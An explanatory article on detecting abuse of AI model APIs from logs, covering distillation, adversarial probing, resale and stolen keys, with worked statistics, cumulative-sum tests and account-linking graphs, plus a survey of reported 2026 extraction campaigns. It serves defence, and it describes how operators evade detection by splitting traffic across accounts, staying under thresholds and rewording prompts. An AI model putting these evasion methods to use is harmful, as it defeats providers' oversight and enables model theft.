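# Detecting high-volume abuse of AI model APIs from query volume, input diversity and grid-like probing

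## High-volume abuse of a model API and the traces it leaves

An inference API (application programming interface) lets customers use a machine-learning model without receiving a copy of it. The customer's program sends an input, such as a question, document or photograph, over the internet, and the provider runs the model on its own computers and sends back the output. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, calls this "query access", meaning the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions, either as labels alone or with the model's confidence in them.

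Query access alone lets an abusive customer copy the model, search for inputs that fool it, resell access, or run up charges on a stolen key. A single request seldom reveals the abuse. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, point out that queries used to copy a model often look harmless individually because attackers take them from natural text and ordinary tasks. A provider therefore has to examine many requests together, and three features of its log can help: sustained volume from few identities, low variety of inputs relative to the number of requests, and queries arranged like a grid.

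### What one log line holds

Record layouts differ between providers, but a record needs roughly the fields below to support all three signals. The example is a request from account A, one of five invented accounts used throughout.

| Field | Example | What a provider can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | API key, account number, payment card, network address | Which requests belong together |
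| Time | 14:03:07 | Rate, and whether it lasts |
| Input, or its hash | "Write a quiz about photosynthesis for a retired nurse" | Variety and structure |
| Parameters | Model name, randomness setting, length limit | Whether a repeated input runs under new settings |
| Tokens | 11 in, 620 out | Size and cost of the request |
| Outputs requested | One answer, no probabilities | How much information each request yields |

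Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account to bill.

An *identity* is any key, account, payment method or network address that ties requests together in the log. The *operator* is the person or organisation behind one or more identities. An operator often has several identities, since one operator can open many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the clues that linked accounts in campaigns against its Claude models. Those links would not have been visible in a log without those fields.

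A provider that prefers not to keep its customers' text can instead store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from each input. Identical inputs give identical hashes, so the provider can still count exact repeats. But with an ordinary hash, changing one comma gives an unrelated fingerprint, so the provider can't tell from the hashes whether two different prompts share wording. To detect that, it would have to extract the shared wording before discarding the text.

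The provider computes all three signals over a *window*, which is a stretch of time or a number of requests. The window for the invented accounts is one day. Liu and colleagues use windows of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole stream of traffic.

### Why each kind of abuse takes many queries

*Model extraction* means querying a model to copy it or one of its abilities. The usual method for language models is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is legitimate in itself. Anthropic notes that AI developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells distillation as a cloud service. Distilling a model without its provider's permission is a form of model extraction, and both companies' terms of service forbid it.

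Extraction takes many queries because each answer is one training example. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes attackers who collect thousands of input-output pairs when no rate limit stops them. Actual campaigns have been larger. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attempt to copy the Gemini models' reasoning in languages other than English that used over 100,000 prompts. The campaigns against Claude used millions.

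An easy way to produce 100,000 prompts is to write one template and have a program fill in the blanks. Anthropic published an approximation of one such prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. Any analyst's software might send that prompt, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

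Some extraction is less repetitive, and a provider that looks only for repeated wording will miss it. Google's analysts inferred the purpose of the Gemini campaign partly from the wide variety of tasks its questions covered. In tests by Liu and colleagues, attacks that drew their queries from Wikipedia text were harder to detect in small amounts than attacks that used templates or stayed within one domain.

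An attacker searching for a fooling input has a different target, usually a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into classes. The attacker wants an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that a person still recognises the original but the classifier puts it in another class. An attacker who cannot see inside the model works by trial and error, starting with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, altering it, sending it, and using the answer to choose the next alteration.

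The number of queries an attacker needs to get an image misclassified depends on what the API returns. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, distinguish attacks that use the probability of each class from attacks that use only the label. The probabilities shift slightly with every alteration to the image, so the attacker can use them to estimate how to alter it next. A label shows only which side of the boundary between classes the image is on, so the attacker needs many highly similar queries, often up to tens of thousands. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives a general figure of 10,000 to 50,000 queries for label-only attacks that aim for one particular wrong label.

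Attacks are coming to need fewer queries, which weakens volume as a signal. In an experiment in the same paper, starting a standard attack from an alteration prepared in advance cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. A volume limit low enough to catch a dozen requests would be too strict for ordinary customers. An attacker can also train a substitute for the target model, search for fooling inputs on the substitute unobserved, and send only the successful ones to the real API. In that case, the provider's best chance is to notice the earlier extraction queries used to train the substitute.

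In *resale*, the operator sells the model's answers and has no particular interest in them himself. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines "shadow APIs" as services that sell indirect access to well-known models on the intermediary's own credentials, get round regional restrictions, and do not document where requests go. The definition excludes intermediaries that publish their routing and software that only forwards a user's own key. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services used in the experiments of 187 academic papers, so the customers are not all criminals. Many are researchers in places where the official API is unavailable or too expensive.

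A reseller's income depends on how much his customers use, so he needs many queries and cheap access. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports prices sometimes 70% to 90% below the official ones, and one service whose faulty configuration exposed a customer base of nearly 900 active users. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists free trials, unprotected customer-support bots, stolen credit cards and reversed card payments as sources of the cheap access. Resellers pool the keys they obtain and use open-source software to spread requests across them, so the traffic on any one key can be ordinary even though the total is large.

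Stolen keys often supply the same market. Malicious software on a victim's computer copies API keys and login tokens from the browser. Kirk's team examined one batch of stolen data from 5,871 infected machines and found dozens of valid API keys in plain text. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers also take keys from badly secured installations of the software that resellers use to pool them. The cloud-security company Sysdig published a screenshot of one attacker's proxy using hundreds of keys from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, many of them probably stolen. In another investigation, Sysdig traced how open endpoints were found by automated scanning, tested for what they could do, and resold through an underground marketplace.

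A thief with a stolen API key has reason to send many queries, because someone else pays and the key stops working once its owner notices. Kirk describes a software architect billed for $25,000 of usage he had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill came to nearly $1 million. The number of requests behind these bills depends on the model and the length of the answers, but the amounts suggest a sharp break with the owners' past use. However, the login-security firm Auth0 warns that thieves often mimic legitimate usage, and advises organisations to establish what their own normal use looks like before they look for anything unusual.

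### How the traces differ

Several simple measures quantify the variety and structure of inputs. The *exact distinct ratio* is the number of different inputs divided by the number of requests, counting inputs as the same only if they match character for character or, for images, byte for byte. A *template* is the fixed wording that many prompts share, with slots whose content varies. In "Write a quiz about photosynthesis for a retired nurse", the slots could be the task, the topic and the persona. The *template ratio* is the number of different templates divided by the number of requests.

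*Grid fill* is the number of different slot combinations seen, divided by the number possible from the values seen in each slot. If a log contains three topics and four personas, twelve combinations are possible, so a customer who has sent nine of them has a grid fill of 0.75.

To find inputs that are alike but don't share a template, the provider needs a way to measure the distance between them. A *near-duplicate* is an input whose distance from an earlier one is below a set threshold. For images, the distance can be the size of the difference between pixel values. For text, the provider can turn each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar inputs, and measure the distance between embeddings.

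| Kind of abuse | Volume | Input variety | Query structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Thousands to millions of requests, often over several identities | Nearly all inputs differ; few templates, unless the prompts come from natural text | Often a well-filled grid |
| Search for a fooling input | Usually thousands to tens of thousands; sometimes a dozen | All inputs differ by a little | A cluster of near-duplicates around one original |
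| Resale | Large in total, possibly modest per key | High, as with any busy application | None of its own |
| Stolen keys | A jump above the owner's past use, unless the thief is careful | Whatever the thief or his customers send | None of its own |

No single column separates all four rows from legitimate use. Counting exact repeats doesn't detect the first two rows, where almost every input is new. Searching for grids can expose templated extraction, but not a reseller with 900 unrelated customers. Near-duplicates suggest a search for an input that fools the model, but Lee and colleagues observe that stills from a surveillance camera also closely resemble one another, so a detector based on similarity may flag them. Query volume comes closest to covering all four rows, but a provider's best customers also send the most queries.

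*Reference traffic* is past requests that the provider believes are legitimate and uses to learn what is normal. *Cover traffic* is ordinary requests that an operator mixes in with abusive ones. A reseller's customers can supply cover traffic without knowing it. According to Anthropic, one proxy network mixed distillation requests with its customers' requests.

### Five invented accounts

The table shows one day of traffic for each of five invented accounts, with numbers chosen so that the signals agree in some cases and conflict in others.

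| Account | What it does | Requests | Different inputs | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copies a language model | 40,000 | 39,600 | 1 |
| B | Sorts a company's support tickets | 40,000 | 38,000 | 1 |
| C | Evaluates a model, legitimately | 8,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| D | Develops software, in the ordinary way | 600 | 570 | 300 |
| E | Searches for an input that fools an image classifier | 20,000 | 20,000 | None (images) |

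Account A fills a template with one of 20 topics, one of 50 personas and one of 40 tasks, which gives 20 × 50 × 40 = 40,000 possible prompts. Account B sends a fixed instruction followed by the text of a ticket, and some tickets have the same text. The two accounts have almost the same figures in the table, although A is stealing and B is a legitimate customer.

Account C runs 1,000 prompts under 8 settings each. The log records the settings in the parameters field, so the input field shows every prompt eight times. Honest research also repeats inputs like this. Zhang and colleagues, for example, averaged all their own experiments over three trials, across several models, to reduce random variation. Account E starts from one photograph and alters it slightly with each request. No two of its images are identical byte for byte, so its traffic is the most varied of the five accounts by an exact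 count, even though anyone who looked at the pictures would call it the least varied.

### True positives, false positives and precision

Suppose a provider flags every account with more than 10,000 requests in a day. The rule picks out A, B and E.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 2 (A, E): true positives | 0: false negatives |
| Legitimate | 1 (B): false positive | 2 (C, D): true negatives |

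The *true positive rate* is the share of abusive cases that the rule flags, here 2 of 2, or 100%. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate cases that it flags, here 1 of 3, or 33%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are abusive, here 2 of 3, or 67%. The first two rates each come from one row of the table. Precision comes from the "Flagged" column, so it depends on the share of customers who are abusers, which in practice is far below two in five.

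Raising the limit to 30,000 requests a day does not fix the rule, which then misses E and still flags B. The true positive rate and the precision both drop to 50%, while the false positive rate stays at 33%. Because A and B send the same number of requests, no limit on daily volume can separate them.

The rates also depend on what counts as a case. In this example, a case is one account over one day. Liu and colleagues count each window of 1,500 queries as a case, so a 1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms for a customer who fills dozens of windows a day.

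## Measuring sustained volume per account

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens that an account may use in a minute, an hour or a day. It protects the provider's machines from sudden overload, so it catches bursts. A customer whose program submits 500 documents at once would hit a limit of 100 requests a minute within seconds. But if Account A spaces its 40,000 daily requests evenly, it sends about 28 a minute and could more than triple its traffic without reaching that limit.

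Lowering the cap risks flagging legitimate users. In *Announcing API Abuse Detection*, Solomon and Vissers point out that a surge of legitimate traffic can exceed a threshold that an attack from many sources stays below. They add that looking for automation helps on websites with human visitors but is of little use on an API, where legitimate requests also come from programs.

A provider can also limit usage over a longer window. In 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions. In an email to customers, which Stark Insider (2025) reproduced, it attributed the strain on its systems partly to account sharing and resale, which break its rules, and partly to customers who ran Claude in the background day and night. According to *Claude Code Usage Limits* (Dubey, 2026), a weekly limit and a five-hour limit both still apply, and all the agents a customer runs share one allowance.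 A weekly limit caps an account's total usage, but it has to leave room for heavy legitimate customers, so an operator can extract data up to the limit every week.

### Five measures of sustained use

The table compares a batch job, which processes many inputs unattended, with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and correct software with little supervision.

| Measure | Calculation | Legitimate batch job | Legitimate coding agent |
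|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and tokens per window | Count requests, input tokens and output tokens separately | Very many similar-sized requests | Long inputs, short outputs |
| Share of hours active | Hours with at least one request ÷ hours in the window | A few hours, often at the same time each night | Working hours, or round the clock |
| Share of all traffic | The identity's requests ÷ the provider's total | Can be among the largest | Small for one developer, large for a big company |
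| Use relative to the subscription | Value of the usage at API prices ÷ subscription fee | Usually none, because the customer pays by the token | Near 1 for a typical developer, far higher for a few |
| Time from sign-up to maximum use | Days from the first request to the first day near the account's peak | One day, if the customer starts with a backlog | Weeks for a team, sometimes minutes for one user on a small plan |

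US security agencies recommend watching several of these. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) advises AI companies to monitor subscription-to-usage ratios, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the advisory also lists round-the-clock use without the idle periods a human would produce.

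Similar numbers of requests can involve very different amounts of work because inputs vary in length. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year of traffic on one inference platform, with 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, and found that inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens.

Total tokens can mislead too, because a coding agent rereads the same files at every step. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that rereading made up 96% of all tokens in its data. Output tokens are more informative, because someone copying a model wants its answers. If all of account A's requests resembled the one in the sample log line, with 11 tokens in and 620 out, it would collect about 25 million output tokens a day. A coding agent with the same total token count, 96% of it rereading, would produce at most about one million.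 However, output tokens do not separate A from a retailer that generates product descriptions.

**Hours active.** Most traffic follows a daily cycle. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that load peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning. An account with steady volume over all 24 hours therefore stands out, but the cause may be innocent. An application may have users in every time zone, and some agents, such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw, run day and night by design (The Star, 2026). When Anthropic announced the weekly limits, it described continuous background use as remarkable and something it wanted to enable (quoted in Willison, 2025).

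Continuous use is still far from typical. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with its coding agent, or 12% of the week. Measuring the share of the week an account is active cannot distinguish one session running all week from fifty, since both score 100%. A provider can tell them apart by adding up session hours. In 2025, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic told subscribers on its largest plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week of its Sonnet 4 model, which is possible only with parallel sessions because a week has 168 hours.

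**Share of traffic.** Being among the largest customers is weak evidence of abuse, because a few customers normally account for most of the load. For one model in Xiang and colleagues' study, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A client could be a single person or an application, such as a chatbot with its own users. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the heaviest users on their platform, who also used many models, may be automated applications, proxies, routers or agents. A proxy might be a reseller, while a router that sends each request to the most suitable model is an ordinary product.

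The change in an account's share of total traffic is more useful than the size of that share. If every account's traffic doubles when a new model comes out, each account's share stays the same. An account whose share doubles has grown faster than the rest.

**Usage relative to the subscription fee.** A flat fee gives customers a reason to use as much as possible. The three agencies describe companies that cut the cost of distillation by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A provider can detect this by valuing each account's usage at per-token prices and dividing by the fee, if it knows what ratios legitimate customers reach. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in companies that pay by the token at $150 to $250 per developer per month, so the same usage on a $200 subscription gives a ratio of about 1. In Jellyfish's data for May 2026,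 the developer at the 99th percentile spent $2,452, which would give a ratio of about 12.

The announcement that Willison quotes mentions a much heavier user, who consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan", at least 50 times the plan's price. It treats the case as a cost problem and does not allege abuse. Automated use does not by itself show abuse either. As of October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, agents that customers build with the company's toolkit still draw on their subscription limits when the customer signs in with the plan.

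**Time from sign-up to maximum use.** Companies usually try a tool with a few people first, and Anthropic's cost guide advises starting with a small pilot group. An operator replacing a blocked account has nothing to try out, so they start at full volume. But a legitimate customer moving an existing workload from another provider does too.

The choice of maximum also matters here. TechRadar's *'I'm already down 25% in seven minutes!'* describes ordinary ChatGPT subscribers who used up a five-hour allowance in minutes after OpenAI merged its limits for chat and coding. Reaching a five-hour limit on the first day is therefore weak evidence of abuse, while staying at the weekly limit from the first week is stronger evidence.

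### How heavy legitimate use has become

Agents have raised the volume that a provider has to accept as normal. A mid-2025 copy of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the typical Claude Code developer's cost at $6 a day, with 90% of users below $12. The current figures are $13 and $30. Prices and models have also changed, so cost is only a rough guide to volume.

Token counts show the growth more directly, and most of it is among the heaviest users. Jellyfish found that weekly Claude Code use at the 90th percentile rose from 50 million to 170 million tokens, climbing steeply from January 2026, while the median stayed flat. Its figures come from its own customers, who may not be typical. On the assumptions above, account A, which is copying a model, uses about 177 million tokens a week, and nearly one developer in ten in the Jellyfish data used that much. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of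 the AI startup Mechanize, told The Star that a single agent running nonstop can use an estimated 700 million tokens a week, about four times as much as account A.

Some people use tokens just to raise their usage count. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* relays a report that Meta employees competed on an internal leaderboard of token use, which covered more than 85,000 staff and listed the top 250. A provider that looks only at volume might struggle to tell a contestant on that leaderboard from a distillation campaign.

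### A baseline for each tier

Usage is so uneven that no single threshold suits every customer. In the model with 2,412 clients, the top 29 averaged about 740 times as many requests per client as the rest. A threshold high enough to spare the average large client would let an average small client, or a thief with that client's stolen key, send several hundred times the client's usual traffic before anyone noticed.

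The provider can instead compare each account with others in its tier, meaning customers on the same plan or with the same kind of use. Solomon and Vissers similarly recommend separating requests by function. They suggest that on a sports website, 150 requests a minute may be normal for fetching scores but alarming for resetting passwords. A model provider could likewise keep separate baselines for its image classifier and its language models.

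Within a tier, the mean and standard deviation make a poor baseline because one very heavy account inflates both. Suppose seven accounts on an individual plan send 150, 300, 300, 600 (account D), 1,200, 1,200 and 40,000 (account A) requests a day. The mean is 6,250 and the standard deviation is about 14,900. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean is therefore about 51,000, which misses account A because its own traffic raised the threshold.

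The median and the *median absolute deviation* (MAD) resist this. The MAD is the median of the accounts' distances from the tier's median. The provider should compute both on the logarithms of the counts, because customers differ by multiples, and on a log scale a doubling is the same distance at any level. An account's score is then

score = (log x − median of the logs) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD of the logs)

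where x is the account's daily requests. The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the logs follow a bell curve. Days without requests need separate treatment, since zero has no logarithm.

In the example, the median is 600 requests. Four of the seven accounts differ from it by a factor of two, so the MAD is the logarithm of 2, or 0.301 in base 10. Account A's volume is 67 times the median, a log distance of 1.82, and its score is 1.82 ÷ (1.4826 × 0.301), or about 4.1. A threshold score of 3 corresponds to about 13,000 requests a day, and A sends about three times that many. If account B is in a tier for bulk processing with a median of 30,000 and the same spread, its 40,000 requests give it a score of only 0.3.

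The provider has to recompute its baselines regularly because usage changes. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and fell into early 2026, while the gaps between a user's requests grew shorter. The provider should use reference traffic where it can, because an operator with enough accounts in one tier can shift a median computed from all traffic.

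### A test that adds up small excesses

A daily score still treats each day separately. An account that is moderately high every day may never cross a daily threshold, although its total becomes large. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − slack)

Here x(t) is the use on day t, and S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. The mean is the use expected on a normal day. The slack allows for ordinary variation, so the total grows only by the amount of use above the mean plus the slack. Days with less use reduce the total, but never below zero. The test raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a set level.

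Suppose the mean is 2,000 requests a day, the slack is 1,000 and the alarm level is 10,000. If an account begins to send 5,000 requests a day, the total rises by 5,000 − 2,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 each day.

| Day | Requests (thousands) | S(t) (thousands) | Alarm above 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | No |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | No |
| 6 | 5 | 12 | Yes |

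A cap of 10,000 requests a day never fires on this account. It does fire immediately on a customer who sends 12,000 requests on one busy day and then returns to 2,000 a day. That customer's total reaches only 9 and then falls by 1 a day.

The method comes from industrial quality control. *CUSUMMean Exp* recommends a Shewhart chart, which compares recent measurements with fixed limits, for detecting sudden, major changes, and a CUSUM for small, persistent ones. Six Sigma Study Guide's *What is a Cumulative Sum Chart?* gives a usual slack of half a standard deviation and an alarm level of about four standard deviations. If normal daily use has a standard deviation of 2,000, the example uses the same slack and a slightly higher alarm level of five standard deviations. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* describes how to judge such settings by the average run length, which is the number of observations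 to expect before an alarm. A provider wants that number to be large for normal accounts and small for abusive ones.

For new accounts, the provider can start the total above zero. JMP cites calculations by Lucas and Crosier (1982) showing that this head start speeds up the response to an early problem and has little effect when there is none. With a head start of 5, the account in the table triggers the alarm on day 3. If a customer sends the expected 2,000 a day, the total returns to zero by day 5.

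An operator who knows the settings can avoid the test by staying at or below 3,000 requests a day, where the total never grows. Setting the mean from an account's own history is the natural choice for spotting a stolen key, but if the provider updates this baseline every week, an operator can raise usage slowly and the baseline will rise too. The tier's median is much harder for one account to move, and it also works for accounts with no history. A provider can run the test with both baselines, replacing x(t) with the account's daily score where usage is very uneven.

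### What volume alone can establish

Query volume can show that an account uses far more than its peers or than it did before, when the increase began, and how much the usage has cost. That is enough to decide which accounts to review first. Volume can't show why the customer sends the requests, and low volume doesn't rule out abuse, because an operator may have split the work across many accounts.

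Suppose that A and B, whose daily request counts are equal, also joined on the same day, bought the same plan, and have always spread their requests evenly over 24 hours. They then have the same hours active, share of traffic, time to maximum use, tier scores and cumulative sums. The length of the answers may differ, since sorting a ticket takes one word and a quiz takes hundreds, and so the value of their usage relative to the fee may differ too. But if B's owner also asks for a draft reply to each ticket, that difference can disappear, and B is still a legitimate customer.

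## Linking accounts run by one operator

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Together the accounts made over 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 per account over the whole period, only slightly more than Account D, the invented software developer, sends in a day.

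To detect abuse spread across several accounts, a provider has to work out which accounts one operator runs, pool their queries, and measure query volume, input diversity and grid-like probing in the combined traffic.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged thousands of exchanges per account, more than the overall average.

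The campaigns targeted different capabilities. MiniMax's requests concentrated on coding agents and the use of software tools. Moonshot's also covered data analysis, image understanding and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek's had Claude reason through varied tasks and write versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship. They also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces scores for training another model.

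Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through commercial proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, some on Anthropic's API and some on cloud platforms that also sell Claude. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one took its place.

The evidence for who was behind the accounts varied by case. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Metadata on Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching that campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within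 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds further cases, which it describes as the most notable rather than typical misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) covers the other companies, including Z.ai. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers a second Moonshot case and a campaign against OpenAI.

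| Campaign, as the accuser describes it | Requests | Accounts | Average per account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in all | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | At most about 860 that day | The Straits Times |
| Z.ai, June to July | Over 3.4 million | 273 | About 12,500 in all | unwire.hk |
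| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day | Tom's Hardware |
| Against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 a day | Tom's Hardware |

A volume threshold might have caught some of Z.ai's accounts, but it would have missed accounts that send two or six requests a day.

The counts can be hard to reconcile. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) reports an earlier claim by Anthropic that Alibaba held 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts. The September figures show about five times as many exchanges from a seventh as many accounts. Both could be right if the 3,500 accounts in the September figures were only those active on the busiest day.

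OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it works through a task, which is hidden from users. In one method, operators copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to decrypt it. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at low volume on 1 July, and 16,000 requests followed on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI then looked for related prompts elsewhere and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, nearly four times as many as it had started with. It attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the operators were one actor.

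OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes the company's defences more generally. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, with a marked increase over the summer. Once OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts.

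In its report on the campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google calls such copying effectively a form of intellectual property theft, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

The US government makes similar accusations. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House alleged "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In September the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say that the companies buy access from a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and that their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

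### How far to trust the accusations

These figures all come from the US government or from companies accusing their competitors. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, which is stronger evidence than one company's log. But its February post includes no account records for outsiders to check and no error rate for its links. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement how many of the users had ties to Moonshot or how often the extraction worked.

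Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment on a later accusation by Anthropic. China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the three agencies on 9 September. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese officials told their US counterparts in July that they were willing to act on proven theft.

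Other critics object to the companies making the complaint. Computer Weekly points out that authors, publishers and artists accuse the same US companies of training on work taken without consent, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Techzine notes that OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its models through its API as late as October 2024, and argues that the size of the alleged Alibaba campaign does not mean it succeeded. These objections bear on whether "theft" is the right word for what the accounts did, but not on whether the accounts belonged together.

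### Choosing the evidence and drawing the graph

The provider begins by deciding which details count as evidence that two accounts have the same operator.

| Evidence | What the provider compares | An innocent reason for a match | How an operator can avoid a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Card or billing account | An employer pays for its staff | Use many cards |
| Network | Address, or a range of addresses | An office, campus or mobile network | Rent proxies in many places |
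| Request metadata | Software version, settings, technical identifiers | Both customers use the same popular application | Strip or vary the details |
| Timing | When accounts start, pause and change model | Same time zone, or the same service outage | Add random delays |
| Templates | Fixed wording in the prompts | Both customers copied a tutorial | Have a language model reword each prompt |

Payment details and network addresses only need a check for equality, but comparing timing takes more steps. The provider can count each account's requests in five-minute blocks, subtract the usual pattern for that hour, and correlate what remains for two accounts. Without the subtraction, every pair of customers in the same time zone would look coordinated, because they all work in the daytime. Requests from linked accounts rise and fall together if a program spreads its load evenly across them, and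 alternate if it uses one account until it reaches a limit and then moves to the next.

Bans also provide useful timing evidence. If a new account starts using a banned account's template minutes after the ban, it may be a replacement. Accounts switching to a new model on its release day is weaker evidence of a link, because many unrelated customers switch that day too.

The provider then draws a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts whose shared evidence is strong enough. Accounts that can be reached from one another by following lines form a *connected group*. If account 1 shares a payment card with account 2, and account 2 shares a network address and a template with account 3, all three are in one group, although 1 and 3 have nothing in common. This lets a provider follow an operator who changes one detail at a time, but a single wrong line can merge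 two groups.

Finally, the provider treats each connected group as one identity and recomputes the signals on its pooled traffic.

### Account A, split a hundred ways

Suppose account A's operator spreads the same 40,000 requests at random over 100 accounts. Each sends 400 requests a day, less than D. In the individual tier from the previous section, where the median is 600, each account scores about −0.4, slightly below a typical customer. A cumulative-sum test with an expected rate of 2,000 requests a day stays at zero.

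Grid fill, the share of possible slot combinations that appear in the log, also drops to about 1%. An account that sends 400 random requests will normally use all 20 topics, 50 personas and 40 tasks at least once, so its log contains about 400 of 40,000 possible combinations.

| Measure | One of the 100 accounts | All 100 pooled | 100 unrelated accounts like D, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 400 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
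| Templates | 1 | 1 | Up to 30,000 |
| Template ratio | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | Up to 0.5 |
| Grid fill | About 0.01 | 0.99 | No common grid |

The last column shows that a hundred ordinary developers together send more requests than A does, so the provider should compare a group's pooled volume with that of other groups of the same size. The structure of the pooled requests distinguishes A from ordinary developers.

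That evidence weakens gradually as the provider links fewer of the accounts. With 50 of the 100 accounts linked, the pooled grid fill is about 0.5. With ten, it is about 0.1, which is still ten times the fill of any single account.

Whether the provider needs to link accounts also depends on how the operator divides the work. A careless operator might give each account one topic, ten personas and all 40 tasks. Each account would then send almost all of its 400 possible combinations, and the provider could detect that small, nearly full grid without linking the account to any others.

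The pooled template ratio is sensitive to unrelated traffic. If a provider wrongly links account D to the group, the number of templates jumps from 1 to 301 and the ratio rises about 300-fold, even though 98.5% of the requests still use A's template. Cover traffic has the same effect, and the proxy network with 20,000 accounts carried a lot of it. A provider can limit this effect by measuring grid fill only on the requests that use each group's most common template.

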